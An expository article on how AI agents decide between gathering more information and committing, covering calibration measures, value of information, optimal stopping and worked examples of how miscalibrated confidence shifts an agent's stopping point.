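# How Miscalibration Changes When AI Agents Stop Gathering Information and Act

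## How an agent should choose between checking and acting

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, chooses an action such as a web search, a shell command or a question to the user, reads the result and chooses again, until it ends the task. On each pass, it chooses, explicitly or not, between gathering more information and committing, which means taking the final action, whether that is an answer, a finished piece of work or a step that nobody can undo. More information lowers the chance of a mistake, but gathering it takes time and money, and often tries a person's patience. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has covered this trade-off since the 1940s and gives exact solutions for simple cases. These solutions depend on probabilities, especially the probability that the current plan is right. An agent usually has to estimate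 that probability itself, and if the estimate is wrong, it may stop too early or too late.

### The loop and its exit

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs. A program around the model assembles the user's request and the available tools into a text prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request to run a tool or a message for the user. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls, ends when the model writes a message, either to report finished work or to ask a follow-up question. In the loop as Bolin describes it, no separate component weighs whether another check is worth making. The stopping rule, which determines whether the agent gathers more information or commits, is implicit in what the model has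 learned to write next.

An agent can also commit before its loop ends. Tool calls can change files on the user's machine, so a command that deletes data is a commitment even if the loop continues for another fifty steps.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) models the loop as a decision problem. The environment has features that the agent cannot see, such as the format of an unopened file. Exploration actions reveal something about those features but carry a penalty. A commit action ends the episode and earns a reward if the result is correct. After each observation, an ideal agent would update its probabilities for the hidden features and choose again. Many real agents follow a fixed habit instead. The paper's examples are ChatGPT Deep Research, which always asked one round of clarifying questions before it searched, and SWE-agent, a coding agent that starts by reading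 through the existing code. Such habits may suit the average task, but they don't depend on how sure the agent is or how bad a mistake would be.

### What makes a probability good

Suppose that before handing over each piece of work, an agent states its confidence, meaning how likely it thinks the work is to be correct. The agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches actual frequencies, so that work given 80% is correct 80% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write this condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that gives 80% to fifty tasks meets the condition at that level if it succeeds at forty of them. It is overconfident if it succeeds at only thirty, and underconfident if it succeeds at forty-eight.

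Discrimination differs from calibration. It measures how well an agent's confidence separates the cases that succeed from those that fail, whatever the average confidence. An agent that gives 90% to every task it will complete and 85% to every task it will fail discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated.

Three measures recur in the literature.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size. With 60 tasks at 90% of which 45 succeed, and 40 tasks at 50% of which 20 succeed, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.
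- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. If two successes have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and the one failure has 0.7, one pair of two is in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin flip.

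ECE measures only calibration, and AUROC measures only discrimination. The Brier score combines both, and Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates them. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate.

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing between cases. We can see this by comparing three ways of assigning confidence to 100 tasks, of which 80 succeed.

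| Forecast | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on every task | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Sorted | 95% on 80 tasks (76 succeed), 20% on the other 20 (4 succeed) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 |
| Sorted but inflated | 99% and 90% on the same two groups | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.875 |

The constant forecast has no calibration error, but it doesn't show which twenty tasks will fail. The sorted forecast is equally well calibrated and identifies most of them. The inflated forecast, taken at face value, has a worse Brier score than the constant one. Yet it contains the same information as the sorted forecast, since anyone with past records could learn to read its 99% as 95% and its 90% as 20%. Relabelling cannot improve the constant forecast in this way, because it gives every task the same probability.

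The size of the ECE depends on how many bins the analyst chooses, and calculating it requires knowing whether each prediction was right, which is often unknown halfway through an agent's task. An agent can also be well calibrated at each step but poorly calibrated for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which a single fair coin flip decides both steps. The agent correctly gives each step a 50% chance of success, and multiplying these gives 25% for the task. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true probability is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. An agent that is about to commit after many steps therefore cannot get the probability it needs by multiplying its confidence in each step.

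### The value of information

Even a perfect probability does not settle whether to check. An agent that is 80% sure of its plan should sometimes act at once and sometimes run ten tests, depending on what the tests cost and what is at stake. The quantity that brings these together is the value of information, the expected improvement in the final decision from seeing a piece of information first, before its cost is subtracted. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who apply the idea to agents that put questions to users, credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961 and Howard's of 1966. For a question or test q it reads:

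V(q) = E[max EU after the answer] − max EU now

EU is expected utility, an action's average payoff weighted by the agent's current probabilities. The second term is the value of committing now to the best available action. To compute the first term, the agent lists the possible answers, estimates how likely each one is and how it would change the probabilities, finds the best action in each case, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's net value is the first term minus the second, minus the penalty for asking. Under the rule Dong and colleagues derive, the agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise commits.

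The order of the two operations in the first term gives information its value, because the agent chooses its action after seeing the answer. If the agent's probabilities are correct, V(q) cannot be negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. If no possible answer would change the action, V(q) is zero, however much the answer would reduce uncertainty. For example, when only one affordable flight is left, a travel agent cannot improve the booking by asking which airline the customer prefers. Dong and colleagues therefore object to methods that ask whenever uncertainty is high, because such methods do not directly account for the stakes of the decision.

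### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a plan for migrating a database, and the plan has a 0.80 probability of being right. Acting on a wrong plan incurs a loss of 100. Redoing the plan incurs a loss of 15 and guarantees that it is right. Testing the plan incurs a loss of 2 and gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, whether the plan is right or wrong. The agent aims to minimize its expected loss.

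Without the test, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20. Redoing has a guaranteed loss of 15, so it is the best choice.

If the agent runs the test, there are four possible outcomes. The plan is right and passes with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, or right and fails with probability 0.08. It is wrong and fails with probability 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, or wrong and passes with probability 0.02. The plan therefore passes 74% of the time, and the chance that a plan that passes is wrong is 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%. Acting after a pass has an expected loss of 2.7, well below the loss of 15 from redoing the plan, so the agent acts. The plan fails 26% of the time, and the chance that a plan that fails is wrong is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. Acting after a fail would have an expected loss of 69, so the agent redoes the plan.

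The expected loss after the test, averaged over the two verdicts, is 0.74 × 2.7 + 0.26 × 15 = 5.9. The test cuts the expected loss from 15 to 5.9, so it is worth 9.1. Running it adds a loss of 2, which leaves a net gain of 7.1. An infallible test would leave an expected loss of 3, from redoing the plan in the 20% of cases where it is wrong, so no test of this plan could be worth more than 12.

The same arithmetic works for any starting probability. Let w be the probability that the plan is wrong. Testing first, then acting on a pass and redoing the plan on a fail, has an expected cost of 3.5 + 22w, including the price of the test. Acting at once has an expected cost of 100w, and redoing the plan at once costs 15. Testing is therefore the best choice when the probability that the plan is right is between 0.48 and 0.955. The agent should skip the test and act if the probability is above that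 range, or skip it and redo the plan if the probability is below.

The upper limit rises with the stakes. If the penalty for acting on a wrong plan is 1,000 instead of 100, the agent needs a probability of 0.996 before it can skip the test. A fixed instruction to commit at 95% confidence would be about right when the penalty is 100 but reckless when it is 1,000. Dong and colleagues criticize confidence thresholds in general for the same reason, since someone has to retune them for every task and every price.

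The example also shows the value of discrimination. If the agent faces the hundred tasks from the table above, with the same losses but no test, the best it can do with the constant forecast is redo every plan, for a loss of 15 per task. With the sorted forecast, it acts on the eighty plans at 95%, for an expected loss of 5 each, and redoes the other twenty, for an average loss of 7 per task. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the sorted one cuts the average loss by more than half because the agent can use it to choose which plans to redo.

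### When to stop a series of checks

An agent can usually run more than one check, and each result affects whether another is worthwhile. This is a problem of optimal stopping, which the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines as choosing when to take a given action based on observations that arrive one after another. The textbook traces the problem to Abraham Wald's sequential analysis. Wald developed his sequential probability ratio test in 1943, in response to wartime demands for more efficient testing of anti-aircraft gunnery. After every trial, the test computes the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. Sampling stops as soon as that ratio rises above an upper boundary or falls below a lower one, whereas the usual procedure had been to fix the number of trials in advance.

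Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, give a modern model of the problem. A decision-maker has two possible actions, each right in one state of the world, and at any time can either act irreversibly or give up some payoff to keep learning. Unless learning reduces the payoff so much that acting at once is always best, the optimal policy is to act when beliefs are extreme and learn when they are moderate. They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and delay. Someone who is nearly certain will probably decide correctly already, so more evidence would add too little accuracy to justify the wait. The range from 0.48 to 0.955 in the database example is a small case of the same pattern.

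The sharp cut-offs apply to a decision-maker working alone. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) adds a rival who may act first and take the larger share of the reward. In that model, players who gather information stop at random times, because waiting risks letting the rival act first, in addition to the cost of the information.

Che and Mierendorff also ask which evidence to look for. Their decision-maker can look for decisive proof that the favoured belief is false or that it is true. Someone who is already fairly sure does best to look for proof that the belief is false, because they either find it or, as they keep not finding it, become confident enough to act. Someone who is very unsure, when evidence is easy to gather, does better to look for proof that the belief is true and to wait for something conclusive before acting. Software testing resembles the first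 strategy, because one failing test can prove a program faulty while each passing test makes the programmer only a little more confident.

#### Why looking one step ahead can stop too soon

In the database example, the agent could run only one test. Now suppose it can run more, each with the same cost and accuracy as the first, and with independent errors. (Rerunning an identical script would not count, because it would repeat the same mistake.) In odds, the plan starts at 4 to 1 in favour of being right. Each pass multiplies the odds by nine, and each fail divides them by nine. After one pass, the odds are 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973, and the agent should act. After one fail, they are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31.

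An agent that looks only one step ahead will now redo the plan, because neither result of a second test would change that choice. A second fail would confirm it, and a pass would only bring the odds back to 4 to 1, where redoing at 15 still beats acting at 20 if no more tests are available. But after a pass the agent could test again, and the single-test calculation showed that a plan at 4 to 1 with one test available has an expected total cost of 7.9, including the price of the test. Counting that possibility, the second test lowers the expected cost after a first fail from 15 to about 14.5. Economists call this gain option value, because it comes from keeping a later choice open.

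The full calculation lowers the expected cost of the whole problem only slightly, from 7.9 to 7.77, because the first test fails only a quarter of the time. An agent with correct probabilities that looks one step ahead can stop too soon but never too late, because if one more check followed by a final decision beats deciding now, one more check with the freedom to continue must beat it too. Stopping now is known to be optimal if it is the right choice under the one-step rule and would remain so whatever further observations showed. The failed database plan does not meet this condition, because a pass on the next test would bring the agent back into the range where it should keep testing.

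The one-step shortcut is common because the number of possible futures multiplies with every further step. Dong and colleagues use it, repeating the calculation after each answer. The shortcut misses the value of two questions that are useful only together, such as asking for a user's budget and travel dates when neither answer alone would change the booking.

### Several places to look

So far the agent has had one plan and one kind of test. Often it has several candidates, such as five functions that might contain a bug, and must choose where to look as well as when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) is the classic treatment of this problem. Its searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. Each box has its own probability distribution over rewards, opening fee and delay before the contents become known. She opens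 boxes one at a time and, when she stops, keeps the best reward she has found.

Weitzman's solution assigns each box a reservation price, the sure reward at which Pandora would be indifferent between taking it and opening the box with that reward as a fallback. She opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so she can rank the boxes instead of comparing a vast number of possible sequences.

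Ranking options by reservation price can put first an option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves 100 or 55 with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper, quicker and safer. Yet the best plan starts with omega, for an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Weitzman's formula gives reservation prices of about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. The reason to open a box early is the chance that its contents will end the search, so only the upper end of its distribution matters. When every box either holds the same prize or is empty, and there is no discounting, the agent should next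 open the box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost.

Weitzman's rule requires the boxes to be independent, and he wrote that it "does not readily generalize". Two of its assumptions fail for most agents. The boxes are linked, since finding that a bug is not in one function makes it more likely to be in the others. An agent can also commit to an answer it has never checked, whereas Pandora must open a box before she can take what is in it.

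#### The version for language models

Ding and colleagues study a variant that drops both assumptions. Exactly one of K boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows each box's probability of holding it. The agent can verify a box, which reveals whether the prize is there, or commit to a box and end the game. Ding and colleagues compare verifying to writing a unit test and committing to applying a fix. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9, each check reduces the final reward by a tenth.

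With two boxes, let q be the probability that the likelier one holds the prize. Committing to that box immediately is worth q. Verifying it first always reveals where the prize is, because if it is empty, the prize must be in the other box. The agent then collects the prize for certain, but discounted once, so verifying is worth γ. The agent should therefore commit if q exceeds γ, verify if q is below γ, and do either if they are equal.

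In their main text, Ding and colleagues state this rule for any number of boxes: commit if the leading probability is greater than γ, otherwise verify. The rule is no longer exact with three or more boxes. An empty first box does not reveal where the prize is, so a check is worth less than γ, and committing can be right at a lower probability than the rule requires. The appendix gives the correct calculation, which works backwards from the last box. Ding and colleagues scored their models against that calculation, so the error in the rule does not affect their experiment.

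The exact comparison is easy to derive. Order the boxes so that q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ q₃ and so on. Any sensible policy verifies in that order, stops when it finds the prize, and after some number m of empty boxes commits to the next one. The prize is in the first box with probability q₁, which the agent collects after one discount, in the second with probability q₂, after two discounts, and so on. If m checks all come up empty, the agent's guess is right when the prize is in box m + 1. The policy is therefore worth:

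W(m) = γq₁ + γ²q₂ + … + γᵐqₘ + γᵐqₘ₊₁

Committing at once has value W(0) = q₁, and it is right when no other W(m) is larger. It is at least as good as a single check when q₁ ≥ γ(q₁ + q₂), which means the leading box's share of the top two boxes' combined probability, q₁ / (q₁ + q₂), is at least γ. With only two boxes, that share is the leading probability itself, which is why the simple rule works there.

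When the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ = 0.6, committing is worth 0.50, one check followed by a guess 0.45, and up to two checks 0.48. The agent should commit, but under the simple rule it would check because 0.5 is less than 0.6. At γ = 0.65 the three values are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.54, so the agent should check. Under a one-step rule it would commit, because one check followed by a guess is worth less than committing. As γ rises, the agent should switch from committing to checking at 0.618. The simple rule makes the switch at 0.5, which leads to too much checking, and the one-step rule makes it at 0.667, which leads to too little.

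With many candidates, the simple threshold can do much worse than guessing at once. Suppose ten boxes are equally likely and γ = 0.4. Guessing at once earns 0.10 on average. The threshold rule keeps verifying until one box has a probability above 0.4, which can take eight checks, and earns 0.067 on average, a third less. When all the boxes are equally likely, the right switching point is γ = 0.5, however many boxes there are.

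In this variant, unlike the database example, a wrong commitment earns zero but does no harm. If committing to the wrong one of two boxes carries a penalty of L, committing is worth q − (1 − q)L while verifying is still worth γ, so the agent should commit only when q is at least (γ + L) / (1 + L). With γ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.80 without a penalty and 0.96 with a penalty of four times the prize.

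Ding and colleagues also consider checks that improve an agent's chances without guaranteeing success. For example, an agent can answer a factual question from memory or retrieve a document first. It should retrieve when γ times the probability of a correct answer with the document is at least the probability of a correct answer without it. An agent that would be right 40% of the time without a document and 60% of the time with one should retrieve if γ is at least two-thirds. To apply this rule, the agent needs both probabilities, including its chance of answering correctly after reading a document it has not yet seen.

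All these results assume known probabilities. Lin and colleagues point out that the classical theory of acting under partial information generally assumes an explicit model of how actions change the environment and how likely each observation is in each state. A decision-maker with such a model can compute its beliefs exactly using Bayes' rule, as in the 2.7% and 69% above. A language-model agent generally has no such model, so it must estimate its own reliability and the value of further information from its training and the text in its context. Errors in those estimates directly affect its choice of when to stop.

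## What a wrong probability does to the stopping point

Whether an agent checks again or acts depends on its estimates of how likely its current plan is to be right, how much the next observation would reveal, and how much harm a mistake would do. An error in any of these estimates can move the stopping point, though not always in the expected direction. An observer who sees only when the agent stopped often cannot tell which estimate was wrong.

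### Three errors in one example

The database plan from earlier has a 0.80 chance of being right. The loss is 100 for acting on a wrong plan, 15 for redoing the plan, and 2 for running a test that is right 90% of the time. Testing first is the best choice, with an expected loss of 7.9.

Suppose the agent believes the plan is right with probability 0.99. It then calculates an expected loss of 1 from acting at once. A failed test would lower its odds from 99:1 to 11:1, which leaves an 8.3% chance that the plan is wrong. Acting would then have an expected loss of 8.3, still less than the loss of 15 from redoing the plan. Since no test result would change its choice, the agent values the test at zero and acts without it. The plan is actually wrong a fifth of the time, so the agent loses 20 on average. Its excess loss, the expected loss of its choice minus that of the best choice available on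 the same evidence, is 12.1.

An agent that believes the probability is 0.40 also skips the test. A pass would lower the chance of error to 14.3%, so acting would then have an expected loss of 14.3, about 0.71 less than the loss of 15 from redoing the plan. The agent expects a pass 42% of the time, so it values the test at 0.42 × 0.71 = 0.3, well below the loss of 2 from running it. It therefore redoes the plan, for an excess loss of 7.1.

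| Agent's belief (truth: 0.80) | Value it places on the test | What it does | True expected cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | Acts | 20 | 12.1 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | Tests | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 9.1 | Tests | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4.7 | Tests | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.3 | Redoes the plan | 15 | 7.1 |

Underconfidence therefore does not always lengthen a search. It does when the only alternative to acting is another check, but here the agent can also redo the plan, which is safe, and with enough doubt it will prefer that to testing. Overconfidence can lengthen a search by making a test look better than redoing the plan. If the plan's true chance of working were 0.40 and the agent believed it was 0.80, the agent would run a test when it should redo the plan at once, and its expected loss would be 16.7 instead of 15.

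A wrong probability can also change what the agent looks for. In Che and Mierendorff's model, a very unsure decision-maker does best with a patient search that never ends in a wrong decision. A fairly sure one does best by looking for evidence that would disprove its belief, and this search sometimes ends in a wrong decision. Overconfidence can therefore move an agent from a slow, accurate search to a quicker one that can lead to error.

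Now suppose the agent has the right probability, 0.80, but misjudges the test, which is 90% accurate. If it thinks the test is only 60% accurate, it values the test at 0.4 and redoes the plan at a cost of 15. If it thinks the test is infallible, it values the test at 12 instead of 9.1, but this does no harm here because it still runs the test and responds correctly to the result, for the usual average cost of 7.9. Overrating a test is harmful when the test is bad enough that the agent should have skipped it. If the test is only 60% accurate and the agent believes it is 90% accurate, the average cost is 16.6, compared with 15 for redoing the plan without testing.

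Finally, suppose the agent knows both the plan's chances and the test's accuracy but thinks a wrong migration costs 30 instead of 100. It estimates an expected cost of 6 for acting now and 6.5 for testing, so it acts, although the true expected cost of acting is 20. An observer who knew the true cost of a wrong migration would infer that the agent was at least 95.5% sure of the plan. That figure is a lower bound on its revealed confidence, the probability that would make its choice sensible given the costs. Its stated confidence would be 80%, which is accurate, so correcting its probabilities would not help.

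All this assumes that the agent acts on what it believes, which it may not do. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes small tool-using models that judged their evidence correctly but rarely acted on that judgment by stopping.

### A run of checks

When an agent can keep checking, rather than just choosing whether to run a single test, a distortion in its probabilities changes how many checks it runs. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and independent checks each point to the right one 70% of the time. The agent stops when it is at least 95% confident, which means odds of at least 19 to 1.

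Each check multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of checks for one answer minus the number for the other. A lead of three gives odds of 12.7 to 1, which is too low to stop, and a lead of four gives 29.6 to 1. An agent that reads its checks correctly therefore stops at a lead of four and is wrong 3.3% of the time. Each check moves the lead toward the true answer by 0.4 on average, so the average number of checks is 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.033) / 0.4, or 9.3.

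An agent may also give evidence the wrong weight. Weight is best measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. An agent that doubles the weight of each check treats a 70% accurate check as if it were 84% accurate, and reaches its 95% threshold at a lead of two checks. If it halves the weight instead, it treats the same check as 60% accurate and continues until the lead is seven. An agent can also weigh the evidence correctly but start with a groundless 90% belief in one of the answers. A single check in favour of that answer then takes it past the threshold, while settling on the other answer requires a lead of seven.

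| Agent | Stops at a lead of | Wrong answers | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each check correctly | 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| Doubles the weight of evidence | 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 |
| Halves the weight of evidence | 7 | 0.3% | 17.4 |
| Starts 90% sure of one answer | 1 for it, 7 against it | 21.5% | 5.7 |

The doubling agent assigns a 96.7% probability to being right when it stops, but it is right only 84.5% of the time. The agent with the groundless belief does almost no harm when its favourite is true, but when the favourite is false, the agent still chooses it 43% of the time.

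An agent that isn't generally overconfident can still double-count evidence if it treats two checks that share errors as independent, such as two web pages that copied the same source. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, simulated a milder case, in which an agent updated as though its signals were independent when successive ones had a correlation of 0.6. Its total loss per task, counting computation and errors, was 0.158, compared with 0.153 when the signals really were independent. The difference was small partly because Shaikh re-tuned the agent's threshold for each kind of signal, which compensates for some of the distortion.

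Stopping at a fixed lead is Wald's test. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) notes that this test minimizes the average time to a decision for a given reliability, so the doubling agent uses its checks efficiently. It behaves exactly like an agent that reads its evidence correctly and stops at 80% confidence, so we can't tell from its stopping record alone whether it misreads evidence or gives too little weight to mistakes.

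The 95% threshold in this example is fixed. A fully optimizing agent would also choose the threshold, and if it overrated its checks, it would set the threshold higher because it would expect to need few additional checks to become more certain. The higher threshold would work against the distortion, and the economic models described below make it possible to calculate by how much.

### How much a wrong probability costs

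A case with two options shows the effect of an error in probability. The agent can act, at a loss of L if it is wrong, or ask a person who knows the answer, at a loss of k. If w is the true probability of being wrong, acting has an expected loss of wL. The agent should therefore ask whenever w is above k/L, but it decides using its own estimate of w.

If the estimate and the truth lie on the same side of k/L, the agent does the right thing and the excess loss is zero, however far apart the two numbers are. If they lie on opposite sides, the agent picks the wrong option, and the excess loss is the difference between the two costs:

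excess loss = |wL − k| = L × |w − k/L|

The estimate matters only by falling above or below the threshold. If it falls on the wrong side, the size of the loss depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove the corresponding formula for any choice between two actions whose payoffs depend on a yes-or-no outcome.

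Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give a weather forecast as an example of harmless miscalibration. On half the days, the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other half, it gives a 60% chance, and it rains on 80%. The ECE is 0.2, which is large, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance is at least 50% would make the same choices with corrected probabilities.

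Across many tasks, an agent will have some near the threshold, and a small bias causes losses on those. Let L be 100 and k be 5, so that the agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds 5%, and let the true chance of error be spread evenly between 0 and 50% across tasks. Suppose the agent always underestimates this chance by 0.02. It then acts when it should ask on tasks between 5% and 7%, which are 4% of the total. These tasks are on average one percentage point above the threshold, so the agent loses an average of 1 on each, or 0.04 per task overall. Doubling the bias doubles both the share of tasks affected and the average loss on each, so the total loss quadruples. In general, the excess loss is about half of L times the density of tasks at the threshold times the square of the bias. In an example from Hu and Wu where every forecast is off by the same small amount, the loss from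 miscalibration is likewise of the order of that amount squared.

For larger biases the two directions part company.

| Bias in the probability of error | Excess loss per task if too confident | Excess loss per task if too doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

An agent that doubts itself enough asks every time, so the most it can waste on a single task is k, here 5, on a question it didn't need. An overconfident agent can waste L − k, here 95, by skipping a question that would have prevented a mistake. This asymmetry depends on the values of k and L, so it reverses where interruptions are very disruptive and mistakes are easy to undo.

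The square law also holds only if the tasks vary. If every task resembles the database migration, the agent loses nothing when it believes the probability is 0.95 but loses the full 12.1 when it believes 0.96.

Usually nobody knows the exact size or direction of an agent's bias. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) examines which threshold to use when only a limit on the error is known, and notes that a mistake in either direction will bring regret. In the example above, if the bias could be anything up to 0.10 either way, asking on every task would keep the excess loss to 0.25, whereas trusting the agent's probabilities could raise it to 1.00. An operator guarding against the worst case would therefore have the agent ask every time.

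### A bound on the loss, and what it leaves out

Shaikh extends the calculation to an agent that is partway through a task and can finish it alone or hand it to a stronger model, a form of escalation. Finishing costs the remaining computation plus L times the chance that the agent fails. Escalating costs a fee plus L times the chance that the stronger model fails. The comparison is between "true belief", the probability of success given everything the agent has observed so far, and the agent's estimate of it. Shaikh proves that

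excess loss ≤ L × E|true belief − estimated belief|

provided the agent switches at the indifference threshold, the belief at which finishing and escalating cost the same.

The bound follows because the agent incurs an excess loss only when the true and estimated beliefs fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The excess loss is then the difference in loss between the two options at the true belief. This difference is zero at the threshold and changes by L for each unit of belief, so it equals L times the distance from the true belief to the threshold. Since the threshold lies between the two beliefs, that distance cannot exceed the distance between them. Averaging over tasks gives the bound.

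The guarantee holds only at the indifference threshold. Shaikh claimed it for all thresholds in an earlier draft, then withdrew the claim with a counterexample. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, escalating has a total loss of 0.25, and the agent has reached its last step. The indifference threshold is then 0.75, but someone has set the threshold at 0.5. If the agent's answer has a 0.49 probability of being right, the agent should escalate under that rule. It estimates 0.51 instead, so it answers alone, with an expected loss of 0.51. The excess loss is 0.26, thirteen times the 0.02 that the bound would allow. The excess can be this large because the two options can have very different expected losses at an arbitrary threshold, whereas at the indifference threshold they are nearly equal, so a tiny error that changes the choice adds little loss.

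Shaikh's bound uses the average gap between the agent's beliefs and those its evidence supports, not the ECE. The ECE compares the agent's estimates with average success rates, and averaging can hide large errors on individual tasks. In the earlier example of a hundred tasks, the constant forecast led to a loss of 15 per task and the sorted one to 7. An agent that gives the constant forecast when its evidence would have supported the sorted one therefore has an excess loss of 8 per task, even though its ECE is zero. The average gap between the two forecasts is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.24, so the bound allows an excess loss of up to 24 per task.

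Shaikh also uses the Brier score to derive a looser bound, which equals L times the square root of the difference between the score of the estimated beliefs and the score of the true ones. Here that is 100 × √(0.160 − 0.070) = 30. This bound's advantage is that anyone with a record of outcomes can compute the score of the estimated beliefs, and lowering that score tightens the bound.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the hidden variation among cases with the same stated probability the grouping loss. They show that it matters most when the corrected probability is close to the decision threshold, because cases whose true probabilities fall on either side of the threshold then receive the same treatment. They tested six pretrained language models on fourteen hate-speech datasets at eleven decision thresholds. Four standard measures of calibration error, including ECE, correlated very poorly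 with how much recalibration improved the decisions. An estimate based on the crossing formula tracked the improvement closely, with an r² of 0.88.

A low ECE limits the loss that miscalibration alone can cause. Hu and Wu show that for decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the worst such loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.1, that is between 0.01 and 0.2, a range wide enough that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the ECE only a loose upper bound. The limit also excludes the grouping loss, which accounted for all 8 points in the example.

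#### Confidently wrong cases

Shaikh tested the theory in a simulation where the weaker model would answer 60% of queries correctly and the stronger one 90%. At each of 40 steps, the weaker model emitted a noisy signal whose distribution depended on whether it was going to succeed, and a policy used these signals to decide whether to escalate to the stronger model. Shaikh then made some failures confidently wrong by drawing their signals from the distribution for successes. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and escalation fell from 47% of queries to 37% even though the system needed more of it.

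The simulation suggests that the agent's main limitation is poor discrimination: it can't tell some failures from successes, and recalibrating its confidence would not change that. Shaikh instead concludes that the binding constraint is calibration, not the decision rule. At 30% contamination, the queries that look like successes include the 60% of all queries that succeed and another 12% that fail. A perfectly calibrated agent would give each of them a success probability of 0.60/0.72, or 83%. That is still above the final threshold of 75%, so the agent would keep them all and make the same mistakes. Recalibration would start to change the final decision only if more than half of the failures looked like successes.

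The decision rule also matters. With correct beliefs and no contamination, a policy that ignored the value of waiting for more signals escalated 68% of queries and reached 93.4% accuracy at a computing cost of 0.129 per query. Full optimal stopping on the same beliefs escalated 40% and reached 96.0% at a cost of 0.111. Shaikh's bound cannot capture this difference because it compares only two options, finishing and escalating now, and leaves out waiting one more step.

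### When overrating the evidence lengthens the search

An agent that overrated its evidence stopped too soon in the run of checks. Economists have studied the same distortion in agents that also choose how much evidence to require, and its effect on those agents depends on how they are allowed to stop.

Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2024), in *Imposing commitment to rein in overconfidence in learning*, model someone who watches a noisy signal to find out which of two equally likely states holds. Watching costs c per unit of time, and a correct guess earns 1. After one unit of time, the watcher can guess right with 84% probability. The watcher believes the signal is more precise than it is and never discovers the mistake. Overestimating the precision has the same effect as overweighting each check in log-odds.

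Overestimating how informative a signal is can give a watcher reasons both to keep watching and to stop sooner. Each additional minute seems to provide more information for the same money, which encourages the watcher to continue (the cost effect). But the evidence already collected also seems more conclusive, which makes further watching look unnecessary (oversaturation). If the watcher can stop at any moment, they also mistake ordinary noise for strong evidence and decide sooner than planned (oversensitivity).

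Their formulas make it possible to compare watchers who read the signal correctly with watchers who double its weight.

| Cost of watching | When the watcher may stop | Correct guesses, signal read correctly | Correct guesses, weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 0.1) | At any time | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| Low (c = 0.1) | At a time fixed in advance | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| High (c = 1) | At any time | 62.0% | 61.4% |
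| High (c = 1) | At a time fixed in advance | 57.8% | 60.4% |

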